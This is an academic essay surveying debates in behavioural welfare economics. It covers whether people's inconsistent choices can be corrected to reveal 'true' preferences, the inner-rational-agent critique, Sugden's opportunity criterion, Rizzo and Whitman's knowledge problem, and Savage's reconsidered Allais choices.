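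The preferences of the other 37 are harder to determine. If none of them wants to be in the scheme, 49 of the 100 workers do, and if all of them want to be in it, 86 do. Applying the 78 per cent figure to everybody assumes that people who follow defaults want the same things as people who don't, which may be false. Suppose that in the better-paid half of the workforce 35 always join, 5 never do and 10 follow the default, while in the other half the figures are 14, 9 and 27. Among consistent choosers, 88 per cent of the better-paid want to join, compared with 61 per cent of the rest. Applying each rate to its own half lowers the overall estimate from 78 to 74 per cent.

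This correction works only if, among people on similar pay, those who follow the default want the same things as those who don't. Goldin and Reck stress that analysts must study how preferences relate to sensitivity to the default before drawing conclusions about the whole population. For a worker who wants to save but keeps losing the form, it seems reasonable to infer that preference from similar colleagues who handed it in. It is less reasonable for someone like Sunstein's Mary, who is content with whichever insurance plan she starts with, because the calculation assigns her a preference she may not have.

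### The principles an analyst has to choose between

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that no method can avoid a value judgement once choices vary with the context. They set out three principles. Normative individualism holds that one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context, and must be better if she would choose it in all of them. Normative context-independence holds that what is better for her does not change with the context. Consumer sovereignty holds that whatever she chooses in a given context is better for her in that context.

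If Nadia chose the same snacks at both times, individualism would imply the other two principles and an analyst could hold all three. But her choices differ, so under sovereignty the apple is better on one day and the chocolate on another, which contradicts context-independence. The analyst has to give up one of those two principles or, like Bernheim and Rangel, decline to rank the snacks.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe P* as preserving all three principles by throwing out the ambiguous choices. That isn't quite right, because Bernheim and Rangel keep conflicting choices unless there is evidence of a misunderstanding. Their complaint that the framework lacks a clear theory of error is fairer. They ask, for example, whether someone who drinks alcohol is making a mistake, given the medical evidence. Under Bernheim's test, a drinker who knows and accepts the risks should be left alone. But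 many drinkers have a vague idea of the risks and have never tried to work them out, and the test doesn't specify how much a person has to know before her choice counts.

Their own proposal, which they call consumer autonomy, is to defer to a choice only if the person is aware of the irrelevant influences on it. They imagine a voter who backs a politician, Smith, partly because Smith's supporters artificially made him more visible on social media. The voter doesn't realise that this affects his choice, so the analyst shouldn't assume that his vote shows what he wants. The analyst should tell him about the influence and let him think again, rather than work out how he would have voted without it.

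Telling the voter is less presumptuous than correcting him, and he can reject the analyst's suggestion. But awareness isn't sufficient, as they acknowledge, since an addict can know what draws him to the drug and still wish it didn't. The analyst also has to decide first which influences are irrelevant, and the voter may disagree. He might think that a candidate who can get himself noticed will be good at the job.

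## The objection that no consistent chooser lies underneath: Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden

An analyst can work out how the voter would have voted without Smith's extra publicity only if that question has an answer. Ten years earlier, Lecouteux had argued with Gerardo Infante and Robert Sugden that such questions often have none. When people's choices change with the context, the three economists saw no general reason to expect a stable preference behind those choices. Their objection is more basic than the usual complaints about correcting preferences, which are that analysts can rarely discover latent preferences, or that governments should respect people's choices even when analysts can.

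### From latent preferences to an inner rational agent

Their argument has six steps.

1. Behavioural welfare economists judge a policy by latent preferences, the ones a person would act on if her attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control were perfect.
2. These preferences must not change with the context. If a customer had a latent preference for cake when cake came first and for fruit when fruit did, the cafeteria director couldn't use it to decide which to put first.
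3. They must also be the person's own judgements, since the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their consistency therefore can't come from an outside scale, as it does when we rank electricity tariffs by price.
4. So there must be some way of reasoning that would lead each person to one consistent ranking if she made no errors.
5. Nobody has described this reasoning or explained why it would produce a single ranking.
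6. The method therefore treats people as though each had a perfectly consistent reasoner inside, behind a layer of faulty psychology.

In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) use the term "inner rational agent" for an assumed capacity to reach context-independent judgements by reasoning without error. In this model, inattention deprives the agent of information, limited cognitive ability causes errors in its calculations, and weak self-control stops it from carrying out its decisions. An analyst who purifies someone's preferences tries to work out what the agent would have chosen without these faults.

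Most of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth steps. A teacher can mark a sum wrong because she knows how to do it correctly. Sunstein and Thaler list four ways in which reasoning can go wrong, but they never describe what correct reasoning would be for a customer choosing between cake and fruit.

Other economists do describe this reasoning, but people don't seem to reason that way. The formula for the patient with back pain corrects her weighting of probabilities as if she had got the odds wrong, even though the survey stated them. Infante and colleagues suggest asking such a respondent what the probability is, since she would presumably repeat the figure she was given. Her choices match those of someone who applies expected utility theory to false beliefs, but this doesn't show that she has false beliefs or that she was trying to apply the theory.

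### A perfect reasoner chooses lunch

Thaler and Sunstein point out that real people lack Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. Infante and colleagues imagine someone who has all three. They start with Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently, and would even pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. He is the same as Joe in all other respects, including his feelings. By Thaler and Sunstein's test, SuperReasoner's choice is what Joe really wants.

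SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He still has to decide how much health is worth how much enjoyment, and the facts may not settle that. He could instantly apply a formula that did, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in behavioural economics or in the theory of rational choice, that such a formula exists. If none does, SuperReasoner has no preference between the two options, though he still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever is in front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following that inclination.

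SuperReasoner's preferences are incomplete, which violates the first of the four consistency conditions. If he were indifferent between the apple and the cake, he would prefer a slightly better apple to the cake, but he may be just as unable to rank those two. The example shows that someone can be free of all four imperfections and still have gaps in his ranking, so an economist can't infer a mistake merely from choices that vary with the display. It doesn't show that most people's preferences have such gaps, or that Joe has one about cake.

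The claim that SuperReasoner would follow the display is weaker. Display influences choice largely by attracting attention, and his attention is unlimited, so it might not influence him. But he would still have to pick something, and tossing a coin would be no more rational than taking the nearer plate.

A critic might insist that a truly rational person has no gaps in their preferences. One reason would be that gaps can cost money. If Joe pays 10p to swap fruit for cake and another 10p to swap back whenever the staff rearrange the counter, he keeps losing money without getting a better lunch. Infante and colleagues reply that someone who refuses every exchange avoids this loss without acting on a preference ranking. Even if the critic is right and SuperReasoner fills the gap by settling on fruit and sticking to it, his choice would be arbitrary. The analyst couldn't predict it or learn anything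 from it about Joe, who has not made any such decision.

### Why slow thinking does not supply the missing reasoner

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, which Kahneman calls System 1 and System 2. Thaler and Sunstein organise their account of people's errors around this division, so one might naturally take the inner rational agent to be System 2. Some economists have built similar models, in which a patient, far-sighted system conflicts with an impulsive one.

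Infante and colleagues think such models may be a reasonable description of a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. They are more sceptical of a model that explains why students in laboratories avoid small risks by supposing that the students have deliberately limited their own access to cash. Even if the mind has two systems, the slow one need not have a complete and consistent ranking of everything. SuperReasoner lacks no reflective capacity, yet he may still be unable to rank the cake and the fruit.

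Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add an argument from evolution. The automatic system (System 1) is older, so it must once have worked without the reflective system (System 2). But System 2 evolved later, on top of System 1, and may never have worked alone. Kahneman describes System 1 as calling on System 2 when it runs into difficulty, which suggests that System 2 assists System 1 more than it controls it. The argument is only suggestive, because a system that evolved later can acquire new abilities, such as long division. Still, an economist who wants to rely on System 2's consistency has to show that it is consistent.

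A simple calculation shows why the psychology of attention doesn't help. Suppose Joe scores each option for pleasure and health, and displaying the cake prominently makes him give pleasure one and a half times its usual weight.

| | Pleasure | Health | Total with fruit in front (pleasure × 1) | Total with cake in front (pleasure × 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Fruit | 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 |

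The weights explain both choices. In 2013 the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published a more elaborate model, in which whatever stands out gets extra weight, and they treat the undistorted weights as those a rational consumer would use. In Joe's case the undistorted weights would presumably be equal, which would make fruit the right choice. But equal weights have no special status here. If he had scored pleasure out of 20 instead of 10, they would favour the cake by 18 to 15. To predict what Joe will eat, we need to know how the display shifts his attention, but we don't need to call any distribution of attention correct. The analyst does need to do that to say which lunch is better for him.

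*Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* argues that, in the most credible psychological explanations, responding to cues is part of how people decide, so removing the influence of every cue would not uncover a decision underneath. Kahneman had warned in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Kahneman rejected the economist Charles Plott's hypothesis that people discover underlying preferences, but later endorsed libertarian paternalism.

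### Hausman on sugar binges, and preferences as evidence

Infante and colleagues also criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had his own reasons for defending purification in a 2012 book. Hausman denies that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. A man who gives his holiday savings to a flood appeal gets what he prefers but may be no better off. In Hausman's view, preferences are only evidence of welfare, and good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. When they aren't, he wants cost-benefit analysts to purify them as far as they can.

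In his reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman divides the critique into three complaints: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying preferences they haven't acted on. To answer the first, he describes a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues that we can infer that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and so that he would choose fruit if he weren't subject to certain flaws. In Hausman's view, this inference relies on ordinary facts about Joe, which Joe could confirm or dispute, and doesn't assume an inner agent.

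Infante and colleagues respond by retelling the story in more detail, without the word "binge". Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can stick to his resolutions too rigidly. In the cafeteria, he decides that today is a day for cake. Later, in front of the mirror and no longer hungry, he looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had been short of cash and had to settle for the fruit, he might have regretted that too. Asking Joe which of these moments represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on whether he is at the counter or the mirror.

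Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right that regret alone doesn't show which judgement to trust. But Hausman's case is stronger if Joe thinks, even while reaching for the cake, that he shouldn't have it. He then already has a preference for fruit when he chooses the cake, and his later judgement agrees with it. In his later response to commentators, Sugden accepts that such failures of self-control are an exception. How many lunch choices are like this is an empirical question that a survey filled in afterwards won't answer.

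Hausman also suggested using unbiased experiments to elicit preferences. Infante and colleagues object that two apparently unbiased methods can give conflicting results. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two gambles, or ask what each is worth to her in money. For some pairs, people tend to choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Choosing seems to use different mental operations from pricing.

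Hausman has since conceded much of this objection in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman 2022), which contrasts two mistakes. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and did not want to die, so we can work out what she would have preferred by correcting her belief. A borderline diabetic friend of Hausman's takes a second helping of chocolate mousse and is ashamed the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her. She may be a careful person who lapsed or, as he puts it, a repressed epicure who hasn't shaken off an ascetic upbringing. An economist who "purifies" her preference would invent a ranking where none exists.

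He still wants cafeterias to display the healthier food. He now argues that some rules of thumb about prudent choices hold for most people, so putting the fruit in front will benefit many customers and do the others little harm. This is a sensible argument for a cafeteria, but it gives up the claim, expressed in the phrase "as judged by themselves", that the director is following each customer's own preferences.

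### Purified preferences without a process of reasoning

A defender of purification can also avoid the fourth step by defining purified preferences without mentioning how anyone arrives at them. We can judge whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together without knowing how she formed them, just as we can see that a timetable is wrong if a train arrives before it leaves. Her purified preferences are then the ones she would have if all her attitudes were coherent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. It wouldn't matter whether she became coherent by reasoning, by luck or with a friend's help.

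Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he must choose the fruit today to do so, knows that the choice is up to him, and intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict, and they would not if he intended to take the fruit instead. We can see this without looking for a rational agent inside Joe.

But Joe would also be coherent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy. Each repair changes one attitude, so neither coherent version is obviously closer to the actual Joe. The defender can choose between them by adopting Hausman's view that preferences are evidence of welfare, and then adding other evidence, such as that health is generally good for people. This need not justify overruling everyone who prefers cake. If a woman's attitudes are coherent and she consistently prefers cake, her preference is better evidence about her own welfare than a general rule is, so the rule matters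 only when several coherent versions of a person are equally close to the actual one. Treating preferences as evidence also explains why the preferences of a hypothetical, coherent Joe should count, since they may indicate what is good for the actual Joe.

This answers the charge that purification needs an undiscovered mental process. A drawback is that, in Joe's case, the decisive consideration is a general belief about health rather than anything he thinks himself. There is also less to correct than a supporter of nudging might hope. The conflict arose only because Joe believed that he had to choose fruit today. If he thinks that an occasional slice of cake is compatible with good health, his attitudes are already consistent. Like SuperReasoner, he may not rank cake and fruit against each other, but the lack of a ranking is not an inconsistency, so this method would have nothing to correct.

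### Thoma on interests that lie deeper than preferences

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with much of the critique but thinks it does not refute Bernheim and Rangel's framework. She first poses a dilemma about latent preferences. If they are actual states of mind that people fail to act on, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are hypothetical, the preferences a person would have in better conditions, then it's unclear why they should count as hers. For example, someone who knew everything in print might no longer want to read, but we can't infer from this whether an actual, ignorant person has an interest in a library.

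Thoma avoids this problem by treating desires as more basic than preferences. Customers arrive at a cafeteria wanting food that is tasty, healthy, cheap or new to them, and they form a ranking of snacks only when they have to choose. Thoma takes these desires to be a person's interests, so a choice can be a mistake by the chooser's own standards if it fails to serve them. Her example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over the mince pies for something less nice because he doesn't know that they contain no meat. An analyst who disregards that choice is still deferring to his desires.

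Even so, some people's desires may not produce a complete ranking. One snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. If the customer's desires for taste, health and economy are vague, there may be no single correct way to trade them off. Thoma therefore agrees with the critics that methods which assign everyone a complete set of latent preferences are more precise than people's desires. These methods also go beyond the evidence, because an analyst who sees a customer take whatever is at eye level usually can't know which of his choices served him worse.

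Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids both problems because it leaves snacks unranked when a customer's choices between them conflict. On Thoma's reading, each of the conflicting choices may be a permissible way of weighing her desires, while a choice she makes every time is good evidence of what serves those desires best. Neither the method nor this reading requires a perfectly rational version of her who would choose consistently.

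Sugden replies that Thoma has moved the problem from preferences to interests. Her reasoning process starts from a person's interests, and he sees no psychological ground for assuming that these are any more consistent than preferences. A customer may care more about his health when he has just walked past a poster about heart disease, and more about pleasure when he smells baking. His choices may change because his sense of what matters changes. Sugden cites Kahneman's maxim that nothing matters as much as it seems to while we are thinking about it. This leaves open how anyone would reason from shifting interests to a fixed ranking.

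This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to calculate a complete ranking from a person's desires. It is weaker against Thoma's defence of Bernheim and Rangel, which doesn't need a complete ranking. If a customer's interests shift with the smell of baking, his choices will probably shift too, and Bernheim and Rangel's method will leave the options unranked. Some commitments are also fairly steady. Hausman mentions a woman who has been a vegetarian for years and is unlikely to order a steak suddenly, though her choice among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes may depend on the company or even the font of the menu. Correcting a false belief about mince pies requires only a steady commitment like her vegetarianism.

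Thoma raises a different worry about her own position. People who want governments to defer to individuals often say that governments should do so even when an individual is wrong about what is good for her. Thoma asks why, if that is the reason for deference, it shouldn't also protect someone who picks the wrong means to her own ends.

### Which kinds of correction the objection defeats

The objection succeeds against an analyst who claims to have found a person's own ranking when the only evidence of a mistake is that her choices vary with the setting. Sunstein and Thaler make this claim whenever they apply "as judged by themselves" to customers who take whatever food comes first. Sunstein responds, in Sugden's paraphrase, that the errors are too obvious and the stakes too high to wait for a definition of error. The errors are sometimes obvious, but when the chooser has no false belief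 and no conflict in her own mind, a mistake is usually obvious only because we are measuring her choice by something other than her own ranking, such as health or money. The planner should then defend that measure openly, as Hausman does with his rules of thumb.

The objection does not rule out correcting false beliefs. Sugden allows that correcting Norma's choice of box may be "unexceptionable". His dispute with Bernheim over compound interest is about how wide the range of cases like hers is.

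The objection also allows a more modest use of the patient's formula. Infante and colleagues compare it to fitting data into an economic model of where unemployed people live. The model assigns every job seeker one home, but some people have two addresses and some have none, so the researcher makes a few arbitrary decisions without claiming to have discovered where anyone really lives. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation. Similarly, the unconscious patient's doctor may reasonably use 0.65 because it fits a theory of risk that she accepts, but she shouldn't say that it is what the patient truly thinks. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, notes that more recent users of the method want to help people avoid supposed mistakes in their private choices, where nobody has to decide for them.

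The objection does not affect Harsanyi's and Goodin's exclusion of malice, which does not depend on finding an error. It applies only partly to the soda tax. Drinkers who know little about nutrition are in Gertrude's position, though their case is less urgent. Those who said in the survey that they drink too much were like Joe at the mirror, and some of them might have answered differently while holding a cold can.

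## Judging policy by the options people have: Sugden, Rizzo and Whitman

If Joe has no settled ranking of cake and fruit, an economist can't advise his cafeteria by working out which he prefers. Sugden responds by dropping preference satisfaction as the standard for judging policy. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman keep part of that standard. They think any intervention should make people better off by their own judgment, but they doubt that a planner could know enough to do this.

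### Advice to citizens instead of planners

Welfare economists usually write as if for a benevolent planner who has to decide what is good for everyone. Sugden writes for citizens who are deciding what to agree on with one another and what they want their government to do. He calls this approach contractarian and takes it from the economists Knut Wicksell and James Buchanan. They thought a community should have as much of a public good as its beneficiaries are willing to pay for, and that the beneficiaries should actually pay.

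In the village hall example, the ramp costs £60 and is worth £120 to Ada and £30 to Ben. Ada could agree to pay £45 and Ben £15, with Carl paying nothing, and nobody would have to decide whether Carl's spite should count. But Carl would give up £110 to stop the ramp, and Ada and Ben together gain only £90 after paying for it, so he could pay them to drop the plan. An economist who relies on voluntary agreements doesn't launder anyone's preferences, including the nasty ones.

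Sugden thinks an economist can advise citizens about markets in the way a financial adviser helps a 30-year-old choose a pension plan. The client can tell that £15,000 a year would be better for her than £12,000. She doesn't need to know whether at 70 she will want to go on a world cruise, pay for care if she has dementia, or leave money for the re-homing of stray dogs. The adviser can tell her that the larger pension is in her interest without having any view about how she should live. How she spends it may matter morally, but neither of them has to settle that now.

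### The opportunity criterion

Under Sugden's Individual Opportunity Criterion, one arrangement gives a person a better set of options, O′, than another arrangement's set, O, if O′ contains everything in O and at least one thing more (O ⊂ O′). In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), as quoted in a review by Godden, Sugden says that from each citizen's own point of view, "more opportunity for that person is better than less".

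An economist can apply this criterion without knowing anything about what people choose. An office trolley with apples, chocolate and crisps is better for Nadia than one with only apples and chocolate, even if she wants something different every day. But the criterion doesn't rank a trolley of apples and chocolate against one of apples and crisps, because neither set contains the other.

Most policies also change what people can get from one another, so Sugden adds a criterion for groups. Suppose Ann keeps hens, Bob bakes, and a loaf costs as much in the market as six eggs. They are free to swap at that rate. At any other rate, one of them could do better in the market. For example, if Bob wanted eight eggs for a loaf, Ann could buy one elsewhere for the price of six. So for any swap the two could carry out with their own eggs and bread, either they can make it in the market or one of them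 already has a clearly better option. Sugden's criterion requires this for every group of people in the economy. If the government banned the sale of eggs, the economy would fail the test, because Ann and Bob would lose the swap at six eggs and get nothing better.

None of this depends on whether Ann's taste for bread is stable. Competitive markets satisfy the group criterion. Sugden (2004) obtained an earlier result of this kind in *The Opportunity Criterion*, for an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational. In *Opportunity and preference learning*, Sugden says he began the project on a hunch that the case for markets could survive if economists had to give up the assumption that preferences are coherent.

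The criterion also counts against a tax meant to correct cola drinkers' mistakes. A shopper and a shop might both be happy to trade at $1.10 for a can that costs $1.00 to produce, and a tax of 30 cents would prevent the trade. The size of the shopper's mistake makes no difference to this result, though it determines the best tax under Allcott and Taubinsky's rule.

Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, argued that this approach has its own limits. One is that an economy either satisfies the group criterion or fails it, so the criterion can't show which of two imperfect arrangements offers more opportunity. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension in which opportunity increases if groups can make a wider range of exchanges. In his example, two economies that did not trade with each other begin to do so. This increases opportunity in his sense, but it also changes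 prices, so some people can afford less than before.

A baker near the border may now have far more people to trade with but a lower income. The pension example gives her no reason to welcome the change, since her options have shrunk. Sugden acknowledges that "markets cannot be fair". In his view, everyone can have a wide range of options only if each person's range may shrink when other people use theirs.

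### What a planner would have to know

Rizzo and Whitman argue against correcting people's preferences because planners lack the knowledge to do it well. They build on Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners could not match the market because the facts they needed were scattered among countless people, some of whom could not put what they knew into words. A factory manager, for example, may have a rough feel for how fast she can raise production before her workers' morale suffers. In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) summarise a similar argument about psychology from their book *Escaping Paternalism*. They list what a planner would have to know about people's minds to improve their decisions.

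Their list is easier to follow with an example of one bias in an invented person, Owen, who drinks cola. Each can does him 50 cents' worth of harm in later life. When he is about to open one, present bias leads him to give that harm only 60 per cent of its proper weight. He counts 30 cents of it and overlooks 20, so a tax of 20 cents would correct for the bias.

The planner can speak of a "proper weight" only if she knows Owen's true preferences. He is patient about next week's cola and impatient about tonight's, and the inconsistency doesn't show which attitude is right. She also has to know how strong his bias is. If Owen gives the harm 90 per cent of its weight, he overlooks only 5 cents of it, and a 20-cent tax is four times as high as it should be. Rizzo and Whitman point out that economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary enormously.

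Owen may already be managing the problem, perhaps by keeping no cola at home and drinking it only at weekends. A researcher who meets him on a Saturday would record a lapse when he is keeping to his rule. He may also respond to the tax in ways that offset its effect. He might eat more biscuits, and Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that drinking less sugary soda leads to weight loss. Or he might drop his weekend rule because the tax seems to be working. Rizzo and Whitman add that self-control weakens without practice, but they rely on an experiment in which two weeks of exercises improved it, which is weak evidence about the effects of living with a tax for years.

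Biases can also offset one another. Suppose Owen has read some alarming articles and believes that each can does him 75 cents' worth of harm. He counts 60 per cent of that, or 45 cents, which is close to the true harm, so the 20-cent tax would overcorrect him. An accurate leaflet would make things worse, because he would go back to counting only 30 cents. Rizzo and Whitman think smokers' biases may offset one another in a similar way. They cite research suggesting that smokers overestimate the dangers of smoking, though they note another study that found smokers' beliefs were about right.

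Finally, the planner has to set one tax for everybody. In a study by the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, 29 per cent of people gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, but 37 per cent gave too much weight to the future. For food, the figures were 15 and 7 per cent.

Some of these difficulties are less serious for a planner who follows Allcott and Taubinsky. She needs to know only the average mistake among people who are about to stop buying, and a direct measurement of it already includes the effects of offsetting biases and self-imposed rules. But to measure the mistake, she must treat some choice as free of error, which brings back the problem of true preferences.

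Rizzo and Whitman also ask for too much when they say that the planner must know the whole distribution of biases before she can tell whether a tax is better than nothing. She could reasonably impose the tax if it would probably help. They are more persuasive when they compare the planner with Owen. He will live with the consequences and can see what works for him, so he has more reason and more opportunity than she does to find out what suits him.

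The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff complained that, on Whitman and Rizzo's account, whatever people do must be best for them. In *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism* (2021), Whitman and Rizzo reply that they are agnostic. They think people's preferences are settled in some areas and unsettled in others. Someone's preferences may cycle among pizza, hamburgers and spaghetti, yet she may still prefer all three to sushi. When she has no ranking, nobody can prove that she chose wrongly, but Whitman and Rizzo see this as the economist's problem, not hers.

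They welcome voluntary training, such as lessons in converting probabilities into frequencies, and accept that governments can usefully supply information. But they object to gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, which are meant to make the dangers more salient. Nobody has said how salient the dangers should be, and they suspect that in practice officials will be satisfied only when smokers do what officials want.

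### Learning from people who choose in good conditions

Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, proposed that officials reduce their ignorance by learning from the choices people make in favourable conditions, instead of relying on their own values. Officials would look at what people choose when they are well informed, when they choose actively, and when the presentation of the options makes no difference to them. They would also look for choices made with attention to the whole decision and without biases such as present bias. An employer unsure whether to enrol staff automatically could follow the choices of workers who choose the same thing under either default, much as Goldin and Reck do. Sunstein adds that this works only if those workers are otherwise like the rest.

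Rizzo and Whitman doubt that they are. People who understand finance tend to earn more, which is a reason to save more for retirement. A low-paid worker who understood everything might still want her wages now. Officials also can't tell which information is relevant to a choice without already knowing something about what the chooser wants. A worker who takes a default as her employer's advice has a reason to follow it, so she isn't necessarily inconsistent if her choice changes with the default.

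In *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioural economics?*, Sugden argues that Sunstein's proposal reverses Hayek's problem. For Hayek, individuals know things that the planner doesn't, so behaviour that looks foolish to the planner may be sensible. Sunstein's officials are supposed to know better than the individual, whose behaviour may be irrational in ways that only the officials understand.

Their main example was fuel economy rules for new cars. Sunstein suggested that such rules might do more good than a carbon tax if buyers neglect fuel costs. American officials had attributed about 84 per cent of the projected benefits of one set of rules to drivers' own savings on fuel. Sunstein cited, as evidence of neglect, a study of car models whose official ratings had overstated their fuel economy. When the ratings were corrected, buyers valued each extra dollar of fuel costs at only 15 to 38 cents.

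Sugden replies that an official rating is only part of what a buyer knows. She may remember how much petrol a similar car used, or know that she drives more gently than most people. After such a correction, she may also distrust the ratings. So she can respond by much less than a dollar for each dollar without being inattentive. He adds that a carbon tax lets people find ways to cut emissions that nobody has to predict, such as living closer to work or keeping their cars for longer. He calls Sunstein's use of Hayek's name "a kind of intellectual mis-selling". He thinks behavioural economists should admit that they sometimes want to make people better off by the economist's judgement, and should defend doing so.

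Sunstein answered his critics in *Come on, man! On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*. He said that the Hayekian approach was not his own view, and that he had been exploring what an admirer of Hayek might make of the evidence on human error. He would not give people's choices the final word, even in ideal conditions, because welfare is what matters to him. He suggested testing Sugden's account of the car buyer, which he called a clever "explainawaytion", the economist Matthew Rabin's word for a contrived rational explanation of an apparent mistake.

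A test would be useful, since Sugden offers no data. But the study also relies on an untested assumption, that an unbiased buyer takes the official rating to be exactly right. Sunstein's disclaimer doesn't remove the knowledge problem either. An official who overrules even well-informed choices for the sake of welfare needs to know what welfare is, and Sunstein concedes that this is contentious.

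### Obvious errors and admitted errors

Sunstein complains more broadly that his critics make simple things complicated. He argues that nobody needs a theory of latent preferences to see that someone who buys an apple thinking it is an orange has made an error. Sugden can agree with this, as he does in the case of Norma's boxes.

Rizzo and Whitman discuss another of Sunstein's examples, in which Jones pays more for one of two identical radios. They reply that Jones is irrational only because Sunstein stipulates that the radios are the same to him, which an outsider usually can't know. This is a fair point about most purchases, but not all. Households that choose a more expensive electricity tariff get exactly the same electricity, so some real people do choose as Jones does.

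The harder disagreement is about whether an error, once found, justifies intervention. Sunstein (2021), in *Voluntary agreements*, argues that when people lack information or suffer from biases, there is reason to help them, potentially through nudges, mandates and bans. Sugden replies that he is advising citizens, not trying to say what matters morally from a neutral standpoint. Citizens can ask their government to protect them from errors they admit to making.

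Most people would probably admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might approve of a regulator that made insurers display the most important clauses prominently. Sugden doubts that car buyers think they neglect fuel costs. Unless they think so, he sees no contractarian case for fuel economy rules.

This gives officials less discretion than the "as judged by themselves" standard, because people have to accept the diagnosis before anyone acts on it. It also leaves some people without help, such as a borrower who is wrongly sure that he understands compound interest and so doesn't ask for protection from his mistake.

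### People who want fewer options

The pension argument assumes that an extra option does no harm. But a man who knows that he gambles might prefer a monthly pension that he can't cash in. The opportunity criterion ranks a pension that he can cash in higher, because it gives him the same monthly payments and one more option. Sugden accepts that someone who recognises his lack of self-control may want to restrict his future options. He concedes that he says little about this in his book, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how often it happens.

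Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo objected that people value a sense of agency, meaning a feeling of competence and control over their choices, as well as options. *Taking psychology seriously* makes a related criticism, calling Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. Sugden agrees that a sense of agency contributes to most people's well-being, as health does. But he thinks each person can pursue it with the options she has, for instance by taking an interesting job that pays less. In his view, economists don't have to weigh opportunity against agency, because opportunity lets each person decide how much agency matters to her.

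That works for the choice of job, but less well for an example that Sugden adapts from Dold and Rizzo. A hypermarket opens near a small German town, and each resident might wish to stay away but find the prices and the range of goods irresistible. Customers' tastes might also change and then spread to neighbours who never shop there. Those neighbours would lose some of their sense of agency without having made any decision. Sugden admits that his book doesn't consider this second possibility.

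He also thinks it entirely believable that the same residents would vote to protect their traditional shops and then drive to the hypermarket. He says his advice is for people as market participants, and that neither the vote nor the shopping trip is more authoritative. But if residents vote one way and shop the other, their choices depend on context. Sugden criticises behavioural economists for treating one context as the one that reveals people's real preferences. He makes no claim about real preferences, but he too picks one context when he advises residents only as shoppers.

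## Do people want their inconsistent choices corrected?

Sugden would let citizens ask their government to protect them from errors they admit to making, and Sunstein and Thaler want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Both ideas depend on what people think of their own choices. To study this, some researchers show people their inconsistencies and let them choose again. Others offer people a chance to restrict their future choices and see who accepts.

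### Savage and the hundred lottery tickets

When Savage first answered Allais's questions about gambles, he chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, a combination that violated the theory he was defending. He then restated the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
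| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, it makes no difference whether Savage holds Gamble 1 or 2, or whether he holds Gamble 3 or 4. Only the first eleven tickets matter, and on those both decisions are the same choice between half a million for certain and ten chances in eleven of two and a half million. Savage decided he would take the half million, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to a new car because the extra cost looks small beside the price of the car, then realises he would never pay so much for a radio if he already owned the car.

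This is the kind of correction that advocates of purification hope for, since nobody overruled Savage. But he couldn't work out from the tickets which of his two answers to change, so he had to consult his own taste. The new layout may also have influenced his decision. Comparing the gambles one ticket at a time hides the certainty of winning that made Gamble 1 attractive.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do as Savage had done. Their 29 subjects answered hypothetical questions like Allais's, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and answered again. Few changed their minds, and most still broke the rule that Savage had decided to obey. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger experiments that have since confirmed the result.

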